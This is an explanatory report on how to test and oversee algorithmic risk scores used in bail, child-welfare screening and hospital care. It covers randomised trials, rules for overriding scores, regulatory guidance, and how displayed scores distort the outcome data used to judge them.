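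In Ben Green and Yiling Chen's laboratory study *Disparate Interactions* (2019), people recruited online also predicted defendants' behaviour less accurately than a risk tool did, even when they could see its prediction. The study tested laypeople's predictions, not real decisions or their outcomes. Lee and colleagues cite further laboratory evidence from Green and Chen that a score can change how people weigh risk against other considerations. A tool could therefore make someone's predictions more accurate and still move their decisions away from what a policy intends.

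Past records also lack some of the outcomes a test needs. If a judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *selective labels problem* and shows that randomising which cases come with a score solves it for comparing decisions made with and without the score.

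Suppose 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two equal groups, and the judge sees risk scores for only one. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people without bail, and 150 of them reoffend. With the score, the judge releases 680, and 130 reoffend. Because the split is random, about the same number of people in each group would reoffend if released. The judge therefore sets bail for about 20 more people who would have reoffended when the score is shown. In both groups, 550 people are released and do not reoffend, so the number of unnecessary bail orders is also about the same. The score prevents about 20 errors, although the total number of errors in either group is unknown.

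### Starting with a silent run

Before a trial, the deployer needs a silent run, with the scores hidden from operators, to check that the tool works on live data.

The simplest check is whether every case gets a score. In a Utah trial, the software could not read some people's records from other states, so it could not score those people and the researchers had to leave them out. In a Colorado trial, workers tried and failed to see the score for 11% of the children whose scores they were supposed to see. A silent run can reveal some of these gaps before anyone relies on the tool. It can also show whether scores arrive before the decision. In Los Angeles, the low-risk alerts did not always arrive in time. Someone should also independently recalculate a sample of scores, which could have exposed the swapped formulas in the Dutch probation algorithm.

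The next thing to check is the number of flags. If a hotline estimates from past records that the tool will flag 500 of 10,000 referrals a year, it should expect about 38 flags in four weeks. If it gets 80, referrals may have become more serious, or a data feed may be broken. If each flag takes two hours to review, 80 flags in four weeks would occupy one full-time worker.

A silent run can show more when the outcome arrives sooner. A hospital learns within days whether a patient deteriorated, so a few months may be enough to check calibration. A model that predicts a child's removal within two years would need a run of more than two years, and few agencies will wait that long. Agencies can instead check the data, timing and volume first and examine the predictions during the trial. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, did this in Colorado by comparing the hidden scores of children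 in the control group with hospital records that the tool's developers never had. Children with higher scores later suffered more harm.

Before the silent run, the deployer should decide whether an analyst who notices an extreme score may warn the operator. A warning could protect someone, but each one removes a case from the comparison. The deployer should also write down which results would stop the launch, such as more than 2% of cases without a score, and keep the launch date flexible enough to act on them.

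### Choosing what to randomise

In the trial, a computer decides at random when the score appears. The unit of randomisation affects how easily contamination can occur between the groups with and without the score.

| Unit | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Gives many units, and the same operators work with and without the score | Operators apply what they learn from visible scores to cases without one |
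| Operator | Each person keeps one way of working | Colleagues discuss scores, and a few unusually skilled operators can distort the result |
| Day | Easy to run where a team meets every morning | Families return on a different kind of day, and staff may save hard cases for days with the score |
| Site | Staff in the two groups seldom meet | With few sites, local differences can look like effects of the tool |

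Randomising by case works badly if the same people keep coming back. Grimon and Mills therefore randomised households, tracked through the mother, and each child kept the same status for later referrals. Randomising households also suited the decision, since an investigation covers all the children in a home. Even so, 80 children in the control group had a score available after their families changed. Grimon and Mills contrast their design with that of Fitzpatrick and colleagues, who randomised by team and day at another agency. Families there got a new assignment at each referral, so the more often they returned, the more likely they were to have had a score at some point.

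Site randomisation also needs far more cases than it seems to, because cases from the same office tend to be similar. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per site and ρ measures how similar they are. With 10,000 referrals from 20 offices and a ρ of 0.02, the divisor is about 11, so the trial is as informative as one with about 910 independent cases. For households with two children and a ρ of 0.4, the values Grimon and Mills assumed, the divisor is only 1.4.

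Randomising by person or household seems the best default for a score that software can show or hide case by case. Randomising by site makes more sense when the tool changes how a whole office works, as the extra supervision in Los Angeles did.

Researchers can look for contamination afterwards. Grimon and Mills checked whether children in the control group fared worse on days when more of the other referrals had scores, which might happen if those cases took up the staff's attention. They found no sign of it, but their estimates were imprecise.

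The scored person should also not know which group they are in, because that knowledge could change their behaviour directly. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that a score affects a defendant only through the judge's decision. But in their Wisconsin trial, defence lawyers could also see the score, so a defendant might have heard about it.

### Fixing the outcomes in advance

If a tool has no effect and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The deployer and an outside evaluator should therefore publish a short list of outcomes to test before the trial, covering decisions, harms, disparities between groups, and workload.

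Data on harms should come from records that the operators don't control. Child removals are a poor measure of harm for a child welfare agency, because they depend partly on whom it investigates. Grimon and Mills used hospital admissions, including injuries and visits related to substance exposure. Evaluators should measure disparities in both decisions and harms, since a tool could reduce investigations of one group while leaving more of that group's children in danger. Measures of workload can include discussion time and the number of alerts per shift.

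The list should also include the smallest effect the trial could detect. The Colorado trial found no significant effect on removals, but it had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change, so the result is very weak evidence that the tool doesn't affect removals.

### Dane County: different decisions, same outcomes

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a randomly chosen half of first hearings after arrest, the judicial officer (called a commissioner) received a printout with the scores and a recommendation. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues wrote that the trial was, to their knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

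The printout changed decisions modestly and outcomes very little. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released without paying money when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. The share of cases with a new crime was 28% with the printout and 27% without it, and there were no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

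Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests and found no significant change in the rate of wrong decisions when the commissioner saw the PSA. The commissioner agreed with its recommendation in about 75% of cases after seeing it and 70% otherwise. Following the recommendation every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, so the human alone did better than the tool alone, the reverse of the invented hotline. The researchers suggested showing the PSA only for defendants with fairly high scores and a flag for violence, but this would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

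Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA may have been poor at separating risky from less risky defendants, since rates of missed court dates rose only slightly with the score. The second is that bail may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. If a score changes 13 decisions in every 100 and 5% of those people respond, fewer than one outcome in 100 changes. If bail does have so little effect, a more accurate tool would not help much.

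### Utah: more release, and a dispute about values

A second PSA trial ran in four Utah counties. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases, randomised by defendant. Judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without hearing from anyone. They released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when the judges had no PSA, and 23.6% when the judges had it.

In Dane County the commissioner was more lenient than the local PSA recommendations, while the Utah judges were harsher than theirs. A trial in one county is therefore weak evidence of the tool's effect in another, because that effect depends on how judges made decisions before they had the tool.

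Whether Utah's shift is an improvement depends partly on values. Imai and colleagues varied how much harm they assigned to cash bail itself and to a new crime. The more harm they assigned to bail, the wider the range of other assumptions under which decisions made with the PSA had better estimated outcomes overall. The finding depends on the researchers having seen everything that influenced the judges, which is plausible because they obtained the same files, including police officers' written accounts of the arrests.

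Another objection in the paper applies to risk scores in general. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that. Some people would stay out of trouble either way, some would reoffend either way, and bail could make others more likely to offend. A judge can't tell from a high score which of these groups a defendant belongs to.

### Colorado: better outcomes without following the score

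The most encouraging trial took place in a large Colorado county, where teams of social workers decide which reported families to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomised 4,681 children. The tool predicted the same outcome as Allegheny's, on the same scale. Teams saw scores only for families in the treatment group. They didn't have to use the scores, but wrote them down in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

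Children in the treatment group did 0.05 standard deviations better (p = 0.046) on an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment. They had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, or about 0.03 fewer per child from a base of 0.17. Children whose scores workers tried and failed to see served as a check, and they fared about as well as the control group.

The total number of investigations did not change, and teams did not investigate more children with high scores, but they seem to have chosen better which cases to investigate within each level of risk. Notes from their discussions suggest that because the score summarised a family's history, teams could pay more attention to the current allegation and to what had changed at home. A deployer that measured only how often staff followed the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

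Several of these results are fragile. The 21% fall in injuries is not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills had registered the six parts of the hospital index in advance, but not the index itself. They also had not registered the share of children with the very worst outcomes, for which they found a 60% fall. The study is also part of a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, two of the field's main model builders, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

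The evidence on disparities is weaker still. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after tracing it to a problem with a software command. Among children with below-median risk scores, Black children in the control group were 60 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated, and that gap largely disappeared when teams saw the score. The sample contained only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

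Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. Unlike the comparison between teams with and without the score, this estimate relies on modelling, because no group of families had decisions made by the tool alone.

### What natural experiments and before-and-after studies add

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied what followed, using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

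Alex Albright studied the default recommendations that Kentucky attached to its risk scores. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, judges departed from the default to set harsher bond conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Testing the score alone would not reveal this disparity, because it arose from how judges responded to the score.

The fading in Kentucky is a reason to avoid short trials. Lee and colleagues describe a similar decline in Virginia, where judges used sentencing scores less over time and the hoped-for gains in public safety did not appear. A three-month trial might measure only the period when the tool is new. It could also miss later benefits if operators need practice before a score helps them.

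Before-and-after comparisons are less reliable than randomised trials, because agencies seldom change only one thing. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, note that Dane County began requiring faster first hearings ten months before it introduced the PSA. Without randomisation, it would have been hard to separate the effects of the two changes. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, more defendants were released before trial after the county adopted the PSA. But MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that most changes in release conditions came at a step before staff had completed the PSA report, so the displayed score could have had only a small effect on them. The county had also used a different risk tool before, so MDRC could not estimate the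 effect of introducing one for the first time.

This may explain why the Dane County trial found no benefit from the PSA even though, according to Advancing Pretrial, most implementation studies link it, "combined with other pretrial improvements", to more release without worse results. The other improvements may have produced the gains in those studies.

### When withholding the score seems wrong

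A trial is meant to find out whether a tool's warnings are useful, so it is too early to object, as some hospitals and agencies will, that the trial denies half the people a useful warning. In Colorado, workers could look up nearly all the information behind a hidden score, and every family became eligible for the tool when the trial ended. An agency that can't launch everywhere at once can also choose at random which offices go first, without delaying the tool for anyone.

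If the deployer is confident that operators need some score, it can randomise between two versions, as in the university admissions experiment. The same design would suit a provider's proposed update. This design can't show whether having a score is better than having none, so a deployer that skips a trial with a no-score group may never find out unless it keeps such a group after launch.

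## Setting the rules for following or overriding the score

The deployer needs rules for what operators should do when they disagree with the tool. Operators can go wrong by following a wrong score, which automation bias encourages, or by ignoring a right one. Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to stop trusting a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is usually more accurate than they are. A rule that makes overriding harder makes operators less likely to ignore right scores but also more likely to follow wrong ones.

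### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases, and every case has one right decision and one wrong one. The tool recommends the right decision in 800 cases and the wrong one in 200. Staff in each office override 200 recommendations, or 20%.

| | Tool wrong | Tool right |
|---|---|---|
| Office A overrides | 160 | 40 |
| Office A follows | 40 | 760 |
| Office B overrides | 40 | 160 |
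| Office B follows | 160 | 640 |

Staff who always followed the tool would get 800 cases right. Office A gets 920 right and Office B only 680. Overriding every fifth recommendation at random would also give 680, because most of the rejected recommendations would be right. Office B's staff therefore need not be especially bad at spotting errors to get this result.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides improve decisions overall only when more than half of them correct a wrong recommendation. If a missed case is as bad as 20 unnecessary investigations, one override that wrongly dismisses a case cancels out 20 that correctly spared a family an investigation. A deployer should therefore count overrides towards investigation separately from overrides towards dismissal.

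In real cases nobody labels the recommendations right or wrong. If a child with a 30% risk comes to no harm, that doesn't prove the score was wrong. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper by staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. To find out whether that is too often, an auditor would have to examine some of the cases where officers followed the recommendation as well as those where they didn't, preferably without knowing the score.

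### The glitch in Allegheny

A software fault in Allegheny let researchers compare how screeners responded to correct and incorrect scores. After the tool's launch in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model could miss parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Most of the recalculated scores were the same as the originals or close to them. The researchers excluded referrals that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that were linked to an open investigation, which left 11,802 referrals.

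At the time, a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal marked a referral for "mandatory" investigation, although a screener could still dismiss it with a supervisor's approval. Screeners overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of those applied by mistake. They were somewhat more likely to override a label when it was wrong, but they still investigated 57% of the mislabelled referrals. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, since a corrected score of 17 is still high and the caller may have reported something alarming.

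Screeners coped better with scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. After visiting these families, investigators accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. Because the investigators never saw the scores, this is fairly good evidence that the screeners had picked out families who needed help.

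It is less clear that the screeners noticed anything wrong with the scores. Their decisions matched the corrected scores better than the displayed ones, but we would expect that from people who listen to the caller and read the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners could still look up the correct records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who start after a tool's launch may not develop the same skill. The corrected scores are imperfect because some records changed after the call, such as who was suspected of the abuse, but the researchers think this had little effect on the scores.

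The screeners also took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among referrals whose corrected score made them mandatory. The researchers found no sign that screeners' willingness to follow the label worsened racial disparities, in contrast to the overrides by Kentucky judges.

### What caseworkers said in Douglas County

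The Allegheny data don't show what people think when a score surprises them. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 referrals. A randomly assigned subset of the referrals went to teams with access to the score, and those teams looked at it after their first discussion.

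The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to dismiss a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker urged the others to take their uncertainty about the child's cuts more seriously. In the other, a team had dismissed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable with that decision, and the team alerted the colleagues who were handling the open referral.

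Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle of little use. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home, which ranged from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. In the transcripts, the teams discussed only the score. They might have found a 12 more useful if the county had told them what removal rate should make them reconsider a dismissal.

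When a score contradicted their decision, caseworkers usually explained the difference away. They argued that the model gave too much weight to old events or couldn't take account of the current report. The second argument was often fair, because the model didn't use what the caller had said. But some explanations rested on a misunderstanding, such as expecting a parent's criminal record to raise the score when the model had no data on those records.

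Eiermann and colleagues never saw a caseworker question a score that agreed with the team's own view. This is probably a bigger problem than caseworkers' stubbornness when a score disagrees with them. If a wrong score matches a wrong first impression, nobody overrides it, so the case won't appear in a log of overrides.

The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but the estimate is imprecise. Given its standard error, a score ten points higher could go with odds of investigation anywhere from about 60% lower to about 80% higher. The recordings date from soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching. The researchers also didn't track what happened to the children, so the study can't show whether the teams were right to stick to their decisions. Grimon and Mills's trial suggests that a score can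 help even when teams don't follow it.

Decisions may have shifted more in Allegheny partly because high scores there came with a default, while Douglas County told staff that the score did not require any particular action. Douglas County also showed the score later in the process.

### What the law expects of the human

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output in any particular case. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Neither duty applies yet. Article 14 mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so it offers little help to an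 agency whose staff ignore accurate scores.

Data protection regulators have been more specific, because the rules on automated decisions apply unless a person is meaningfully involved. In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that agencies may use automated risk selection without specific legislation if a person then makes a meaningful assessment. Agencies must first have investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination.

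Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, turns that standard into questions for agencies, such as whether assessors could make the decision without the algorithm, whether they can consider facts it leaves out, and whether they have to complete a minimum number of cases a day. The draft discusses both automation bias and algorithm aversion, and stresses that it is not a checklist. The authority published the final version in July 2025. Like the draft, it covers people, technology and design, process, and governance, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

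The United Kingdom's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is stricter about individual cases. The draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
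- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of their involvement. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no meaningful human involvement. This guidance doesn't cover law enforcement, but section 50A of the UK legislation on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) has applied the same basic test there since February 2026.

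Formal authority to override a score can mean little in practice. The European Union's TechDispatch, which is not an official policy position, describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. The paper recommends that when operators rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the deployer treat the tool as if it made the decisions itself.

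None of these documents sets a target for the override rate, which seems wise. Office B would have met a 20% target, and any office could meet one by overriding scores at random. A very low rate is still a good reason to read some files. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an early version of this approach. The regulator wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and couldn't show that they had assessed its output.

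### Choosing the rules

The deployer can combine several rules, each of which can fail in its own way.

| Rule | What it is meant to prevent | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for dismissing high-scoring cases | Ignoring a correct warning | Most entries use the same stock phrase |
| Written reasons for departures in both directions | Careless overrides of any kind | Overrides drop as soon as the form is introduced |
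| Second review | One person's misjudgement | The reviewer almost never disagrees |
| Protected time | Following a score without checking it | Operators decide seconds after the score appears |
| Training on known wrong scores | Following a wrong score | Trainees begin to reject correct scores too |
| No penalty for justified overrides | Following a score out of fear | Staff tell colleagues about doubts that they leave out of the file |

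### Written reasons and second reviews

Requiring reasons for only one kind of decision makes that decision take more effort than the other. Allegheny's approval rule worked this way, since a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a "mandatory" case but not to investigate a low-scoring one. This suits a deployer that considers missing a child at risk much worse than investigating a family unnecessarily. But the county was already investigating about as many cases as its resources allowed, so investigating more high-scoring families meant investigating fewer others. The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that such a rule can change decisions, although the score itself may have caused much of the rise.

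Requiring reasons for overrides in both directions is fairer to families with low scores, but an operator in a hurry can still avoid the form by agreeing with the score. To offset this, the deployer can also ask for a short reason in a random sample of the cases where the operator followed the score. Asking for one every time would take a lot of staff time. At two minutes each, 80 decisions a day would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. The record that the ICO wants for every decision could be much shorter, such as a note of which documents the operator opened.

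A useful reason includes a fact that someone can check. "The child has moved in with her grandmother" is more helpful than "score seems too high". If several Allegheny screeners had written "the score looks low for a family with this much history", a supervisor might have traced the faulty queries. In Douglas County, written reasons could have revealed the mistaken belief about criminal records. No one has directly tested whether written reasons improve decisions about risk scores. The closest support is research, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias.

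The evidence for using a second reviewer has a similar gap. The European Union's TechDispatch recommends that a second person check critical decisions, either after the first person or independently at the same time. The reviewer should read the file before seeing the score or the first decision, so that the check is independent. This takes more time, so it may not be possible for an urgent hospital alert.

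A supervisor who reviewed only overrides could correct at most 40 of Office A's 80 errors and 160 of Office B's 320, because the other half occurred when staff followed wrong recommendations. It would be better to review every override that could leave someone in serious danger, plus a random sample of the remaining decisions, including those where staff agreed with the tool.

### Protected time

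De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance on decision support. Much of this research comes from aviation and other technical settings, so the size of the effect at a hotline or in a court is uncertain. But an operator who has no time to open the file is unlikely to discover that the score is wrong.

The deployer could protect that time by letting operators postpone other work when a score and the file disagree, and by reducing the caseload if they often have to. A fixed number of minutes per case would work poorly because the time needed varies widely. The Douglas County teams spent about 12 minutes on an average referral, but as little as one minute on some and as much as 40 on others. A daily quota based on the average would put the most pressure on the difficult cases. For emergencies, where postponing other work isn't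 possible, the deployer should decide beforehand which checks a nurse can skip.

### Training on known wrong scores

The European Union's TechDispatch recommends showing trainees examples of the tool's failures. It cites research on industrial process control in which direct experience of failures reduced automation bias. Job experience alone may not be enough to prevent this bias. In a study of 27 radiologists that the paper also describes, wrong AI suggestions made even the experienced radiologists less accurate.

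Trainees may learn to distrust the tool altogether, since people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat a mistake. Training should therefore mix wrong scores with correct ones. Suppose 30 screeners each judge 20 closed cases, and the trainer has altered the score in four of each screener's cases. This gives 120 judgements on wrong scores and 480 on correct ones. If the screeners reject 80% of the wrong scores and 5% of the correct ones, they resemble Office A. If they reject 20% of both, they resemble Office B. Either way they override 20% of all scores, so the deployer could not tell the two patterns apart from the override rate alone.

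People may be more alert in a test than during normal work. Airport security addresses this by inserting images of fictional weapons into real X-ray scans during routine screening. A hotline can't do the same with false scores, because a screener might act on one and send an investigator to a real family. It could instead repeat the exercise with closed cases every few months. Staff could decide some of those cases without a score, to keep the skill that Allegheny's screeners relied on.

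### No penalty for justified overrides

An operator who follows a wrong score can blame the tool, but one who overrides a score that turns out to be right has to defend a personal decision. Following the score is therefore safer for the operator, even when it is worse for the person being scored. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor might reverse its dismissal "because of the score".

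Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that harsh punishment for mistakes can discourage people from challenging an algorithm, and the British regulator advised in 2019 that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalised for overriding one. Support for a rule against penalising overrides comes mostly from such guidance and from cases like the Polish one, rather than from controlled comparisons. The rule also seems to conflict with the finding that accountability reduces automation bias. The two are compatible if the deployer judges operators by how they reached a decision, using only what they could have known at the time, and applies the same standard to those who followed the score.

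Suppose a screener dismisses a referral with a score of 19 after a doctor confirms that the reported injury was accidental, and the child is later hurt in an unrelated incident. The override was still justified. A screener who dismissed the same referral without opening the file would deserve criticism even if the child were never hurt.

People who are free to override an unfair tool may not correct its unfairness. The European Union's TechDispatch describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. They also tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. This supports Green's argument that governments should not rely on human oversight to make a flawed tool acceptable. A deployer should at least compare how often staff override scores upward and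 downward for each racial and income group, and read the written reasons wherever the rates differ.

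## How a displayed score changes the data it is judged by

Any check on a tool in use, including a comparison of override rates, depends on records of what happened to the people it scored. Once operators act on the scores, those records partly reflect the tool's influence. A deployer that judges a tool only by how well its predictions match the records can therefore withdraw one that saves lives or keep one that causes deaths.

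### Preventing the predicted outcome

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues describe a tool that gives up to six hours' warning of dangerously low blood pressure in ward patients with sepsis (*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, 2025). Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never drops, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

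Suppose the tool flags 100 of 200 patients. Without treatment, 30 of the flagged patients and 5 of the others would develop low blood pressure. Treatment halves the cases among flagged patients to 15, so the total falls from 35 to 20. But the tool's measured accuracy also falls, with its positive predictive value dropping from 30% to 15% and its AUC from about 0.72 to 0.64. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the models paired with the most successful treatments may look the least accurate.

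### Causing the predicted outcome

In another example from the same paper, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a predicted chance of 9%. Doctors therefore don't offer the machine, and the patient dies, which appears to confirm the prediction.

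Most such patients would have died anyway. But if the 9% is correct and nobody survives without the machine, nine of every 100 die because of the rule. The records list 100 deaths, with no indication that any were avoidable.

The ECMO case is hypothetical. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes a similar risk when doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts death. It also cites medical research in which self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions affected survival, so the problem is not purely theoretical.

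### Recording more about people already flagged

A score can also change how much neglect an agency records without changing how much occurs. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 families, and 100 families in each neglect a child. A hotline uses its scores to send investigators to 60% of the families in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second. If the hotline chooses families at random within each neighbourhood, and investigators find every case of neglect among the families they visit, they will record about 60 cases in the first and 20 in the second.

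Neglect is equally common in both neighbourhoods, but the records now show three times as much in the first, so the scores appear to have been right. If the tool also uses past contact with the agency as an input, as New York's does, the extra visits can raise the same families' later scores.

### Retraining on the altered records

Retraining the model on these records can repeat the effect. In the ECMO example, the new model is trained on the deaths of patients who never received ECMO, and it lowers the predicted survival of similar patients from 9% to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital won't find out whether it now works for such patients.

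When people act on a score and prevent the outcome, a model retrained on the results underestimates the risk of not acting. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital that uses a model to choose which discharged patients get follow-up care. Suppose 30% of a certain group return to hospital without follow-up and 15% return with it, and the hospital offers follow-up when the predicted risk is above 20%. The first model predicts 30%, so the group gets follow-up and only 15% return. The retrained model predicts 15%, so the hospital stops the follow-up and 30% return. The next model predicts 30% again, and the cycle repeats. Retraining more often would only make the hospital switch more often.

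### A radiotherapy rule that costs lives and raises the AUC

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical centre that wants to reduce overtreatment with palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects. The centre decides to reserve the treatment for the patients with end-stage cancer who are likely to live longest. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the rule excludes them.

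But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre now withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit and continues giving it to those who don't. Some invented numbers illustrate the effect, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours: alive after six months | 70 | 70 |
| Fast tumours: alive after six months | 50 | 30 |
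| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | about 0.60 | 0.70 |

When a model divides patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in the 2023 version of their paper. The model here predicts survival, so sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow tumours. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the outcome that the model classed correctly, here the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast tumours. Before the rule, these are 58% (70 of 120) and 62.5% (50 of 80), which average about 0.60. After the rule, both are 70%. Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises to 0.70 because the gap in survival between the groups has widened.

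### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a deliberately simple setting, with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome, and one feature that divides patients into two groups. The outcome can be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. Before the tool is introduced, clinicians treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a cut-off. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

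In this setting, a model and its cut-off are *self-fulfilling* if the AUC after launch is at least as high as it was before. The model is *harmful* to a group if that group has worse outcomes than it had under the old policy. This definition of "self-fulfilling" is broader than the everyday meaning, because a tool that helps patients can also meet it.

If neither group's outcome is certain and treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, the tool is always self-fulfilling. If treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the AUC always falls. Harm occurs exactly when the new rule withdraws a treatment that helped a group or introduces one that hurts it. None of these conditions involves the model's accuracy on past records, which is a further reason not to rely on a validation study alone.

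Together, these results show what a change in AUC means in each situation.

| Who is treated under the new rule | Who was treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

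Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC rises if that group's outcomes move away from the other group's and falls if they move towards them. The radiotherapy rule belongs in the first row. If no one received the early treatment before the sepsis alert was introduced, the alert belongs in the last row and its falling AUC is good news.

In their simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling tools without assuming extreme treatment effects, and the AUC could rise by more than 0.1. The table is harder to apply, because few hospitals treated everyone or no one before introducing a tool, and Allegheny's hotline was already investigating some families at every level of risk. The AUC can also fall because a model works poorly on new patients. The paper recommends the table only for looking back at a tool deployed without a proper evaluation. Still, the table is a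 good reason not to interpret a change in AUC without knowing how people were treated before the tool was introduced.

### Why perfect calibration can mean that nothing changed

The same paper proves that if a model was calibrated on past records and is still calibrated after launch, then for each group either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect on the predicted outcome. If the model predicts 50% survival for a group, being calibrated both before and after launch means that 50% survived in both periods, so the tool can't have changed that group's survival.

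A calibration check would have flagged the harmful radiotherapy rule, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survive. It would also have flagged the useful sepsis alert, which predicts a 30% risk where the observed rate is 15%. In these simple cases, the direction of the error distinguishes harm from benefit, because outcomes are worse than predicted with the radiotherapy rule and better than predicted with the sepsis alert. In a real hospital, the same errors could come from sicker patients or a change in how staff record diagnoses.

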